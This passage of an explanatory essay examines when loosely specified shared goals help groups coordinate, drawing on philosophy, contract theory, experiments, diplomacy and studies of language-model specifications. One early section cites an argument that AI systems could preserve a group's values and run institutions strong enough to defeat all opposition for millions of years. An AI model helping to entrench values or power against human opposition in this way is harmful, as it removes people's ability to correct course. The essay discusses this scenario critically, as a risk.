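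Her preference loses its force if it rests on a mistake. If she joined the orchestra as part of a cascade, learning that the orchestra was about to fail should change her mind. The result of an accident also has no special authority over people who never shared the preference, such as the buyers in Arthur's market who favoured the losing technology.

### Could values lock in permanently?

Longtermists, who regard the effects of present actions on the far future as a moral priority, worry about the same process. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes value lock-in, in which one set of values comes to dominate the world and persists for an extremely long time. Most past societies accepted practices that now seem monstrous, such as slavery, so permanently fixing the values of any one of them would have been a disaster. People today are probably making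 moral mistakes too, so MacAskill wants to keep options open. His historical example is Confucianism, which was one of several competing schools in ancient China until the Han emperors adopted it. It then remained influential for most of two thousand years.

A society's values usually change because rulers die, their successors have other ideas, and records decay. Advanced AI might remove some of these causes. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI systems could store a detailed description of a group's values, correct any copying errors, and run institutions that followed those values for millions of years. They added that the institutions would have to be strong enough to defeat any opposition.

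The evidence from people is only partly reassuring. Small minorities overturned conventions in the laboratory, cascades collapse when new information arrives, and the East German state disappeared within a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall. But these changes all depended on people being able to meet dissenters, hear news or leave, and the worry is about a world where someone has stopped them from doing so.

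A better reason for doubt is that lock-in would require several conditions to hold together. One group, or an alliance that never broke up, would need control almost everywhere. Its AI systems would have to follow its values without drifting from them, and nobody, including the group's later members, could retain the power to change course. If any of these conditions failed, change would become possible again. Strict permanence is therefore unlikely in any particular case, though values that lasted only a thousand years could still do enormous harm.

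Even perfectly preserved values might leave many choices open. An institution whose founding document committed it to promoting human flourishing would have to keep deciding how to weigh prosperity against music, and what to do in situations the document's writers never imagined. These choices would not be determined by its values, so they could again depend on accidents.

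## Why a loosely specified shared goal might help people coordinate

When a group has to work out what its values require as it goes along, its members may quarrel over any question they have left open. For example, the members of an orchestra who agree to serve the musical life of their city must still decide what to play, where and for whom. They could have settled these questions when they founded the orchestra, but philosophers, lawyers and economists have suggested several reasons why it might be better to wait, each of which depends on certain conditions.

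The reason the goal is loose also matters. Perhaps nobody has considered whether the orchestra should visit schools, in which case the members have left a real question open. Perhaps half of them take the goal to mean school concerts and the other half new music, and everyone assumes the rest agree, so they disagree without noticing. Or perhaps the manager plans to rent out the hall for weddings and chose the wording so that no one would object, which is deception.

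### Plans with gaps in them

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), the philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the plans of a single person, using the example of a trip to Boston next month to visit a sister. The traveller buys a plane ticket now but leaves open how to get from the airport to the house, because people can't work out everything in advance and often know more later. The incomplete plan is still useful because it rules out buying a ticket to Paris for the same days and gives the traveller a reason to fill in the missing steps in time.

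Bratman then gives five conditions that are together enough for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston.

1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out locking the other in the trunk of the car.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and responds to what the other does.
4. Other things equal, each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
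5. All this is more or less out in the open.

The travellers need not have the same reasons for going, or agree on the details before they set out. Members of an orchestra can likewise share a goal before they have settled the program, as long as they intend to make their plans for it fit together. Bratman thinks such intentions can explain how a string quartet coordinates even if the players believe they owe one another nothing. But a manager with a secret purpose violates the fifth condition, and members who read the goal differently may not meet the first, because they may intend different things.

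This account shows that people can act together on an incomplete plan, though not that they do better with one. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to doubt that they do in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People who cannot communicate tend to coordinate on whatever stands out to all of them. When Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. An agreement to meet "somewhere convenient" would not have helped them. Similarly, players who know only that they should serve the city might arrive with forty different scores.

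Schelling's point is decisive when people must act at once and cannot talk. A loose goal then needs a supplement, such as a conductor who decides or a rule that last year's program stands until someone changes it. Bratman's travellers can talk, and bargaining over the details is part of what their shared intention is for. The groups that Centola and colleagues studied agreed on a name even though no candidate was obvious, but they used trial and error, which is not an option for an orchestra on its opening night.

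### Agreeing on less than everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that judges and legislators who disagree about basic values manage to make law together by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements". These agreements come in three kinds.

| What people agree on | What they leave open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle | What it requires in particular cases | Murder is wrong, but is abortion murder? |
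| A mid-level principle | Both the theory behind it and its application | Government may not discriminate by race, but may it adopt affirmative action? |
| A particular outcome, with a modest reason | The general theory | The law should protect endangered species, whether for nature's sake or for possible medicines |

A loosely specified goal is an agreement on a general principle. Sunstein is more interested in agreements on particular outcomes, where people know exactly what to do and differ only about why. His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to aim at deterrence, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to the prevention of crime.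 The commission based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences. The resulting guidelines were precise, and past practice stood out as a starting point in the way Schelling described. Sunstein concedes that relying on past sentences may also have carried over old prejudices.

The commission's success is therefore a reason to leave theories open, which is different from leaving the goal open. Sunstein's evidence for general principles is that they make some institutions possible. Countries in Eastern Europe adopted constitutions full of abstract provisions whose meaning people then disputed. American legislators created large regulatory agencies by agreeing only that regulation should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety". The drawback is that people who took no part in the agreement often have to decide what it requires. In the orchestra, whoever draws up each season's program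 will have a good deal of power over what the goal means.

Two of Sunstein's other arguments do apply to loose goals. Orchestra members who lose an argument about this year's program lose less if nobody has rejected their general view of what an orchestra is for, because they can try again next year. A group that has left its principle open can also change its mind about what the principle requires, just as the meaning of equality in American law has changed.

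Vague wording may only hide disagreement until it does more damage. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people's moral views will come together, notes that people with very different worldviews all value health, wealth and autonomy, but takes this as a reason to expect only very limited convergence. Sunstein would reply that people sometimes avoid an argument out of respect, as friends do when they agree not to discuss the Middle East. That is a good defence when everyone knows about the disagreement, but not when members wrongly believe that they agree.

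Before adopting the goal, the members could find out fairly easily whether they interpret it differently. Each could say privately how it applies to a few likely cases, such as an invitation from a school or a grant for new music. If the answers conflict, the members can settle that point, appoint someone to decide it later, or go ahead knowing that they differ. If most people have no answer, the question really is open. This would not expose a manager who was willing to lie, so the members need binding terms to protect against that.

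### Contracts with open terms

Binding terms can also do harm. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that when a court cannot verify some parts of what people do, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even if the court could verify them. The economist Eric Rasmusen explains that an unspecified term can serve as a threat against someone who would otherwise take advantage.

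Suppose a violinist saves 2 by preparing badly, no court could establish that she did so, and next season's engagements are worth 3 to her. If her contract guarantees the engagements, she gains 2 by preparing badly. If the contract leaves them open and the orchestra would respond to poor preparation by not inviting her back, she would lose 3 to save 2, so she prepares well. This works only if the orchestra would carry out the threat and wouldn't also drop violinists who prepared well.

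The strongest economic argument for precision is in Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). In their model, people feel entitled to the best outcome their contract allows. Those who get less retaliate in ways no court can punish, which Hart and Moore call shading. An aggrieved caterer, for example, might skimp on the ingredients of a wedding cake. Hart and Moore assume that a person imposes a loss of θ dollars on the other side for each dollar she feels short-changed, where θ is at most 1.

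Suppose the catering is worth 100 to the family and costs the caterer nothing, θ is 0.2, and they leave the price open until the week of the wedding. They settle on 60. The family had hoped to pay nothing, so it feels short-changed by 60 and does 12 worth of damage. The caterer had hoped for 100, so it feels short-changed by 40 and does 8 worth of damage. The total loss is 20, and it would be 20 at any other price, because changing the price reduces one side's grievance and increases the other's by the same amount. If they had fixed the price six months earlier, when the family could choose among many caterers, both would have accepted it as the going rate and lost nothing.

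A fixed price has its own drawback if values and costs can change. Hart and Moore give an example with three possible situations.

| Situation | Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 9 | 0 |
| Both high | 20 | 10 |
| High value, low cost | 20 | 0 |

At a price of 9, the seller refuses to trade when the value and cost are both high. At 10, the buyer refuses when both are low. A contract that allows any price from 9 to 10 makes trade possible every time, but the buyer and seller can quarrel over the price when the value is high and the cost is low. If the situations are equally likely and θ is 0.5, the contracts compare as follows.

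| Contract | Average gain from trade, after shading |
|---|---|
| Price of 9 | 9.67 |
| Price of 10 | 10.00 |
| Any price from 9 to 10 | 12.83 |
| Any price from 0 to 20 | 6.50 |

A narrow price range does better than either fixed price, but a wide one does worse than both. The narrow range also loses its advantage if the parties rarely need to adjust the price. With a 90 percent chance of high value and low cost, and a 2 percent chance that both are high, a fixed price of 9 does slightly better than the range.

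Hart and Moore conclude that people should fix the terms on which their interests conflict most, such as price, and leave more room elsewhere. This would explain why employment contracts often set the wage and let the employer choose the task. An orchestra could similarly fix how it divides its income and leave the program open. Hart and Moore admit that their assumptions about resentment are strong and need experimental testing.

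### Weighing the costs

A calculation with invented numbers combines these considerations. Suppose the orchestra could agree now on a precise program for five years. The members would lose 3 units of value by bargaining over it, and they expect to lose another 4 because the city will change and the program will fit badly later. Alternatively, they could adopt the loose goal, which has a 0.3 probability of leading to a dispute. They would lose 10 units if there were a dispute and nothing otherwise.

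| Probability of a dispute | Cost of the precise program | Expected cost of the loose goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 |

The loose goal has the lower expected loss until the probability of a dispute reaches 0.7, above which the precise program does. In general, the threshold is the loss from bargaining plus the loss from misfit, divided by the loss from a dispute. If the city were more predictable and the loss from misfit were only 1, the threshold would fall to 0.4. If instead a dispute would split the orchestra and cause a loss of 20, the threshold would be 0.35.

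The probability of a dispute depends heavily on why the goal is loose. If most members have a preferential gap between school concerts and new music, they can accept either, and a dispute is unlikely. If half of them already count on one and half on the other, a dispute is close to certain once the money runs short. If the manager is hiding something, the members will estimate the probability at 0.3 when the manager knows it is much higher. The comparison also leaves out the option of fixing only some terms, which will often be better than either extreme.

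### Whether precise words would do better

In *Why is Language Vague?* (2025), a paper that dates back to 1999, the economist Barton Lipman makes an argument that seems to count against vague goals altogether. He considers a speaker and a listener who want exactly the same thing. The speaker observes something, such as a man's height, and sends one of a limited number of messages, which the listener then acts on. A language is precise if each message corresponds to a definite set of heights. It is vague if the speaker sometimes chooses between messages at random, so that a word is only more likely for some heights than for others.

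Lipman proves that, if a best way of communicating exists, some precise language does at least as well as any vague one. In the proof, a speaker using a vague language sometimes chooses randomly between messages. The average result of that choice cannot be better than the result of sending the best of those messages, so the speaker might as well always send that one.

In Lipman's example, a listener must pick out Mr. X at an airport, knowing only whether the speaker called him tall or short. With two other travellers and evenly spread heights, the best rule is for the speaker to say "tall" when Mr. X is above the median height and "short" otherwise, and for the listener to approach the tallest or shortest person accordingly. The listener then finds him 58.3 percent of the time. If the speaker instead tossed a coin whenever Mr. X's height fell in the middle fifth of the range, this vagueness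 would lower the figure only slightly, to 57.3 percent.

A precise goal can still leave a lot open, so the theorem does not show that groups should specify their goals completely. As Lipman points out, "above six feet" is less informative than "six foot two" but no less precise. An orchestra could commit to at least four free concerts a year and specify nothing else. Everyone would know what would break that commitment, although it settles very little. The theorem also compares the best vague language with the best precise one, which assumes that people can agree on exact boundaries without effort. The 3 in the orchestra's calculation represents that effort.

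Some goals, such as "serve the musical life of the city", use words that are vague in Lipman's sense. Lipman rejects several simple defences of such words. He argues that differences in context don't justify a vague word like "tall", because people could use one exact boundary for babies and another for basketball players. Uncertainty doesn't justify it either, because a speaker who is unsure of a man's height could report her uncertainty precisely.

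Égré and Spector question the last of these replies in *Explaining vague language* (2024), arguing that a vague word can sometimes be strictly better than a precise one. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) makes a similar case for "around", which lets a speaker convey how unsure she is, as in "around forty people came". Lipman answers that exact categories for her state of belief would do at least as well if she could use them without extra effort, but agrees that real speakers can't.

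Lipman doubts that people have put up with an inferior way of talking for thousands of years, and concludes that the standard models must be missing something. It may be that people cannot foresee every situation. Contracts require "appropriate care" because the parties fear being bound by exact instructions in circumstances they never imagined. Lipman knows of no good formal model of this, but it is the most plausible defence of a vague goal, and it applies best to groups that expect very unfamiliar choices.

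### Paretotopia and viatopia

Two writers on the future of AI have proposed goals for society that deliberately leave open what society should end up like. One goal is the engineer Eric Drexler's Paretotopia, the range of futures in which more or less everyone gains a great deal. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) imagines that advanced AI multiplies the world's resources a thousandfold, and argues that rivals would then have much less reason to fight over shares. He stresses that many different policies could be compatible with Paretotopia, so nobody has to impose a single pattern on the world.

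Suppose two parties each hold half of everything, and each values every doubling of its holdings equally. The table shows how many doublings each would gain from an equal split or a 90-to-10 split.

| Growth in total resources | Equal split | Taking 90% | Left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 |
| Thousandfold | 9.97 | 10.81 | 7.64 |

After thousandfold growth, even the party with 10 percent is far better off than today. But taking 90 percent instead of half adds 0.85 doublings in every row, so growth alone does not reduce the incentive to be greedy. Drexler recognises this in a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and argues that people judge gains relative to what they have now, so the difference between two enormous fortunes seems small.

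The risk of conflict gives a better reason for restraint. If a failed attempt to take 90 percent leaves a party with what it has today, then with 50 percent growth the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 41 percent. With thousandfold growth, the chance must be above 92 percent, because the party would risk a much larger gain.

The argument is weakest where people want things that growth cannot supply to everyone. Drexler concedes that status and power over others remain a problem, that rivals would still need to feel secure, and that great technological change will be disruptive whatever happens. Rivals would also have to believe in the growth before it arrived. Paretotopia ranks futures the way a set of utility functions ranks a person's options, with one function for each party. It puts an equal split and a 90 to 10 split both above today, but it doesn't rank either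 above the other, so the parties still have to bargain over which split to choose.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill proposes aiming for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know which way to go. He rejects utopianism because past utopias look appalling to later generations. He also rejects protopianism, the approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because the arrival of AI far more capable than people would raise many problems at once and society would need some way to choose among them.

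MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It also includes public debate in which better arguments tend to win, and keeping many futures possible, which would guard against value lock-in.

In the comments on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the forum version of the same essay, Simon asked when viatopianism and protopianism would recommend different actions, since protopians presumably want the same goods. MacAskill's own example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer. But the list includes both abundance and safety with no way to weigh them against each other, so it leaves that choice open too. Simon also suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route. Toby replied that markets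 can at best guarantee that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, which could still leave billions of people as poor as they are today. Paretotopia is more demanding because those people would have to gain.

Charbel Raphael, commenting elsewhere, likes the idea of viatopia as a shared culture but expects it to be hard to create, since shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. He adds that countries did this with the United Nations Charter, which aligned them while leaving them different. Another risk is that a libertarian and a socialist could both endorse a "near-best future" while expecting opposite results. They might still agree on preventing a catastrophe, each for their own reasons. They would find it harder to agree on which institutions to protect from being overturned, another item on MacAskill's list, because whoever designed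 those institutions would influence every later decision.

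## Experiments and cases on vague and specific shared goals

In most experiments, groups perform better with precise goals. Psychologists typically tell some groups to reach a definite target, such as 20 finished items in ten minutes, and tell others only to do their best. *The effect of goal setting on group performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) pooled 23 results comparing specific, difficult goals with nonspecific ones. Groups with the specific goals did better by 0.80 standard deviations, give or take 0.35. This means the average group with a precise goal outperforms almost 80 percent of groups without one. Moderate and even easy targets also helped, though less.

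This is the strongest evidence against loose goals, but it may have little to do with coordination. If precise goals worked by helping people coordinate, as Schelling's argument suggests, they should help most when group members depend on one another. Kleingeld and colleagues found no such pattern, so the benefit may come mainly from extra effort.

These experiments also don't test how a group with a loose goal chooses what to produce, because the experimenter has already decided that. The target sets only the amount. Similarly, an orchestra could aim to sell 10,000 tickets or as many as possible, but the players couldn't work out from either goal whether to visit schools or perform new music.

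Specific goals can also hurt group performance. When members of interdependent groups had targets for their own output, group performance fell by 1.75 standard deviations, although this figure rests on only six results. In *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance*, Van Mierlo and Kleingeld (2010) had groups build towers under time pressure. Groups with individual targets cooperated little and did badly, while groups with a nonspecific goal unexpectedly cooperated and performed well. Van Mierlo and Kleingeld suggest that when a task requires both speed and accuracy, a difficult quantity target may tempt people to take risks that keep them from reaching it.

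### Vivid visions and long lists of values

Leaders often describe an organisation's purpose much more loosely than they would a production target. Carton, Murphy and Clark (2014), in *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, scored the vision statements of 151 Californian hospitals for words that call up a mental image, and counted the values each hospital listed. For 92 of the hospitals, they had full figures on heart attack patients readmitted within 30 days. Vivid visions were associated with fewer readmissions, but only at hospitals that listed four values or fewer. At a hospital with a single value, a vivid vision corresponded to about two fewer readmissions a year.

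Hospitals with vivid visions may differ in other ways, so Carton and colleagues also ran an experiment. They put 186 full-time employees into online teams of three to design toys. Some teams read that the company's toys would "make wide-eyed kids laugh and proud parents smile", while the others read that customers would enjoy them. Each team worked once with one company value and once with nine. Seven children rated the designs out of 100. The vivid vision raised the ratings by about 16 points when teams had one value, but made no clear difference when they had nine.

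Participants judged the two visions equally specific, and hospitals with more specific visions had no better results, so these findings do not favor specific goals. A picture of laughing children still leaves open what toy to build. The experiment therefore suggests that a goal can leave much open and still be useful, as long as it comes with few competing values. Nine unranked values resemble a large set of utility functions, because one design will rarely do better than another on all nine.

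Carton and colleagues think vivid visions work by giving people the same understanding of their purpose, which helps them coordinate. Their evidence for this is weak. They measured shared understanding by the overlap in what team members wrote about their goals, and this overlap had a correlation of only 0.06 with coordination. The interval around their estimate of the whole chain, from vision to shared purpose to coordination to better toys, barely excluded zero.

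### Rigid and flexible contracts

Hart and Moore's theory implies that open contract terms cause resentment. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested this in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence* with students in Zurich who traded as buyers and sellers over 15 periods.

1. Each buyer chose a type of contract. A rigid contract fixed the price, while a flexible one set a minimum and let the buyer pick any price up to 140 later.
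2. Sellers competed for the contracts in an auction, which pushed the fixed price or the minimum down to about 40.
3. A computer set the seller's cost at 20, with a probability of 80 percent, or at 80. When it was 80, the rigid price was too low for trade, and each side received 10 instead.
4. After learning the price, the seller delivered normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or paid 5 extra to deliver low quality, worth 100.

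Buyers chose rigid contracts half the time. If sellers had cared only about money, they would never have paid to do worse work, so buyers should always have chosen flexible contracts.

| | Rigid | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, low cost | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality, low cost | 94% | 75% |
| Joint profit, low cost | 117.2 | 108.7 |
| Joint profit, high cost | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Buyer's profit overall | 77.9 | 68.9 |
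| Seller's profit overall | 18.1 | About 27 |

Sellers sabotaged their work more often under the contract that paid them more. This fits the idea that they resented getting less than the contract permitted, and it is hard to explain if they resented low pay itself.

With flexible contracts, buyers earned about 9 units less and sellers earned about that much more, so the total hardly changed. If people behaved the same way whatever the chance of high costs, flexible contracts would produce more in total once that chance passed about 24 percent, but buyers would prefer them only above about 48 percent.

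In one variation of their experiment, Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, and sellers sabotaged less, which supports Hart and Moore's case for a narrow range. In another, they replaced the auction with a random draw from the same distribution of prices, and sellers often sabotaged rigid contracts too. Fixing the terms therefore prevented resentment only when people had competed to set them. An orchestra manager who imposed a five-year program might cause as much resentment as a loose goal would. In a later paper, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, the same researchers found that the basic effect persisted when traders could make informal agreements and renegotiate.

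### Games with an unknown danger point

Imprecision was far more harmful in an experiment on avoiding a shared disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip bought paid each group member 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, every member lost 15 euros. Before buying, students proposed a total for the group and made non-binding pledges.

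When students knew that their group needed to buy 150 chips to avoid a loss, eight of ten groups bought enough. When the threshold was known but the size of the loss was uncertain, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of 20 groups avoided the loss. These groups proposed buying about 167 chips on average but bought fewer than 80.

Suppose a group is exactly on course for a known threshold of 150. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves 1 euro but causes a loss of 15 euros. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributing that chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her. Every contributed chip also pays her 5 cents, so she gets back 20 cents for her euro. She does better to keep the chip, although contributing it is worth 2 euros to the group as a whole.

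By the same calculation, cooperation can sustain itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this by varying the range.

| Threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
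| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Uncertainty about a threshold also does harm in other games. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did worst when they did not even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, although *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that not every study finds this.

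In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed money over ten rounds. Nine of ten groups reached a known threshold of 120 dollars. When the threshold could be anything from 0 to 240 dollars, only three of ten gave that much. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between 108 and 132 dollars, seven of ten did, though with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance.

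Giving less was not always a failure to cooperate in this game. Under the widest range, a group could be sure of avoiding the loss only by giving up all its money. The best total for the group was about 107 dollars, and groups gave 101 dollars on average.

The players in all these games knew exactly what they wanted, which was to keep their money, and were uncertain only about a fact. If an orchestra aims to serve its city, no fact would settle whether that means school concerts or new music. Members with no preference between the two have no reason to hold back when the others choose one. Threshold games are therefore of little use for understanding such goals. They are more relevant when a loose goal demands sacrifices, because members who can't tell whether the group has done enough will find it easier to leave the effort to others.

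### Resolution 242

Diplomats sometimes choose loose wording because they cannot agree on anything more precise. In the war of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. In November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which Britain had drafted. It called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and for every state in the region to be able to live within secure and recognised boundaries. A rival draft from India, Mali and Nigeria demanded withdrawal from all the territories but never came to a vote.

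Israel took the missing "all" to mean that it could keep some of the land. Arab governments pointed to the French text, which reads more naturally as "the territories", and to the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war. The lawyer John McHugo later argued that the missing word proves little, since a sign telling people to keep dogs on a lead near ponds in the park applies to all dogs and all ponds without using the word "all".

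Everyone on the Council knew about the disagreement. India's delegate said before the vote that his government understood the text to require full withdrawal. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, replied that delegations had their own interpretations and that only the resolution itself would bind them. The governments' preferences were firm and opposed, not incomplete.

The wording let the Soviet Union and the United States vote for the same text and let Israel, Egypt and Jordan all accept it. Later negotiators used it as a starting point. Egypt and Israel invoked it in their 1979 peace treaty, under which Israel left the whole of Sinai, and Jordan and Israel invoked it in their 1994 treaty. Both treaties drew exact borders, so the parties eventually had to settle what the resolution had left open.

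Elsewhere the parties never agreed on what Resolution 242 required. The UN's envoy, Gunnar Jarring, asked Egypt and Israel for commitments in 1971. Egypt was willing to make peace in return for full withdrawal, but Israel refused to return to its 1967 lines, and two years later they were at war again. The dispute over the West Bank has lasted more than half a century. Palestinians also had little reason to accept the resolution, which mentioned them only indirectly, as a refugee problem. Sunstein warns that people who agree on a general principle leave its meaning to whoever applies it. Nobody had the authority to apply this resolution, so each government kept its own reading and Israel kept control of the land in the meantime.

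### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a fairly precise goal but leaves open who must do what. The goal is to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. "Well below" is vague, but the numbers limit how much the goal can be stretched. Each country chooses its own target, submits a new one every five years, and has no legal duty to achieve it.

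The earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The United States nearly stayed out of the Paris Agreement too, because the final draft said that developed countries "shall" adopt targets covering their whole economies. A binding duty might have required the Senate's approval, so American officials insisted on "should", and the French chair changed the word. Almost every country then joined, including China and India, which had no binding limits under Kyoto.

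The drawback is that the national targets together fall short of the shared goal. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept their pledges in full, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. Both estimates were lower than the 3 to 3.5°C it had expected when countries adopted the agreement.

Hurlstone and colleagues see the same pattern as in the threshold games, where players facing an uncertain threshold pledge less than the group needs and then give less than they pledged. They also cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so the temperature goal may have helped even though nobody knows exactly how much warming is dangerous.

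Uncertainty about the climate is probably not the only reason for the shortfall. The students who knew they needed 150 chips had an obvious way to split the effort, and more than half of them bought exactly 15. Countries that differ in wealth, population and past emissions have no such obvious split. A precise goal may therefore achieve little if the division of effort has not been agreed and no split is obvious.

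### Written rules for language models

Companies that develop language models write long specifications of how the models should behave and use them in training. These specifications combine strict rules with loose aims such as objectivity. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the specifications don't determine what a model should do. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that set the two against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's costs.

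Zhang and colleagues gave more than 300,000 of these requests to 12 models from four companies, and used a language model to score how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 requests. Some of this divergence reflects the companies' different aims, so comparing the five OpenAI models, which share one published specification, is more informative. Three models, including one of the five, judged whether the answers complied with this specification. The judges found that all five answers failed to comply in 0.7 percent of cases where the five models answered alike, and in 9.7 percent of cases where they diverged most.

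Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to the specification. Sometimes two principles conflicted. For example, a model that had to assume good intentions and avoid causing harm could break the first principle by refusing and the second by helping. In other cases the specification left a choice open. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused and only some suggested safer forms of protection, but the judges accepted every answer.

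Pairs of judges agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of answers. For example, they disagreed about whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is factually accurate if everything in it is true. The 9.7 percent figure uses the majority's verdict. If one judge's objection had been enough, it would have been 49.4 percent.

Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Different answers also matter less for models that work separately than for musicians who must play together. The results show that training several models on one loose text does not make them fill its gaps in the same way.

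More precise wording has had mixed results. In a test by Kundu and colleagues, described in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model trained on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity behaved fairly well, but more specific principles gave developers finer control. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports early signs that clearer rules and fixed methods of interpretation make models' readings more consistent.

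But *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that models did not agree with each other significantly more when principles were less ambiguous but more complex. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer 72 percent of the time. Repeated runs of a single model matched only 81 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement would remain even if one model did all the interpreting.

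Adding rules can also weaken existing ones. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models that checked answers against a rule were more lenient when the rule appeared among many others than when it appeared alone. This happened even with some of the highest-ranking rules in OpenAI's specification. The toy designers who had to keep nine values in mind may have faced a similar problem.

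### When looseness helps, and what cases cannot show

Looseness helped traders whose costs might change, and diplomats who could not have agreed on a precise text. It did the most harm when people could leave necessary sacrifices to others, or when nobody could decide what the words required. Precise targets worked best for groups that already knew what they were supposed to produce. None of the experiments tested a group whose members had preferential gaps between different ways of meeting their goal, though in theory a loose goal should harm such a group least.

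The two diplomatic cases cannot establish that loose wording caused what followed. Diplomats tend to choose such wording when they disagree most, so the later disputes might have arisen under any text. If the Security Council had insisted on exact borders in 1967, it might have agreed on them a year later or passed no resolution. Egypt and Israel made peace only after another war and heavy American pressure and aid, and nobody can say how much the resolution contributed.

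Famous agreements are also a biased sample. Talks that collapse over a precise clause leave no treaty to study, and vague declarations that achieve nothing attract few historians. A better test would compare many negotiations, including failed ones, in which the parties began equally far apart.
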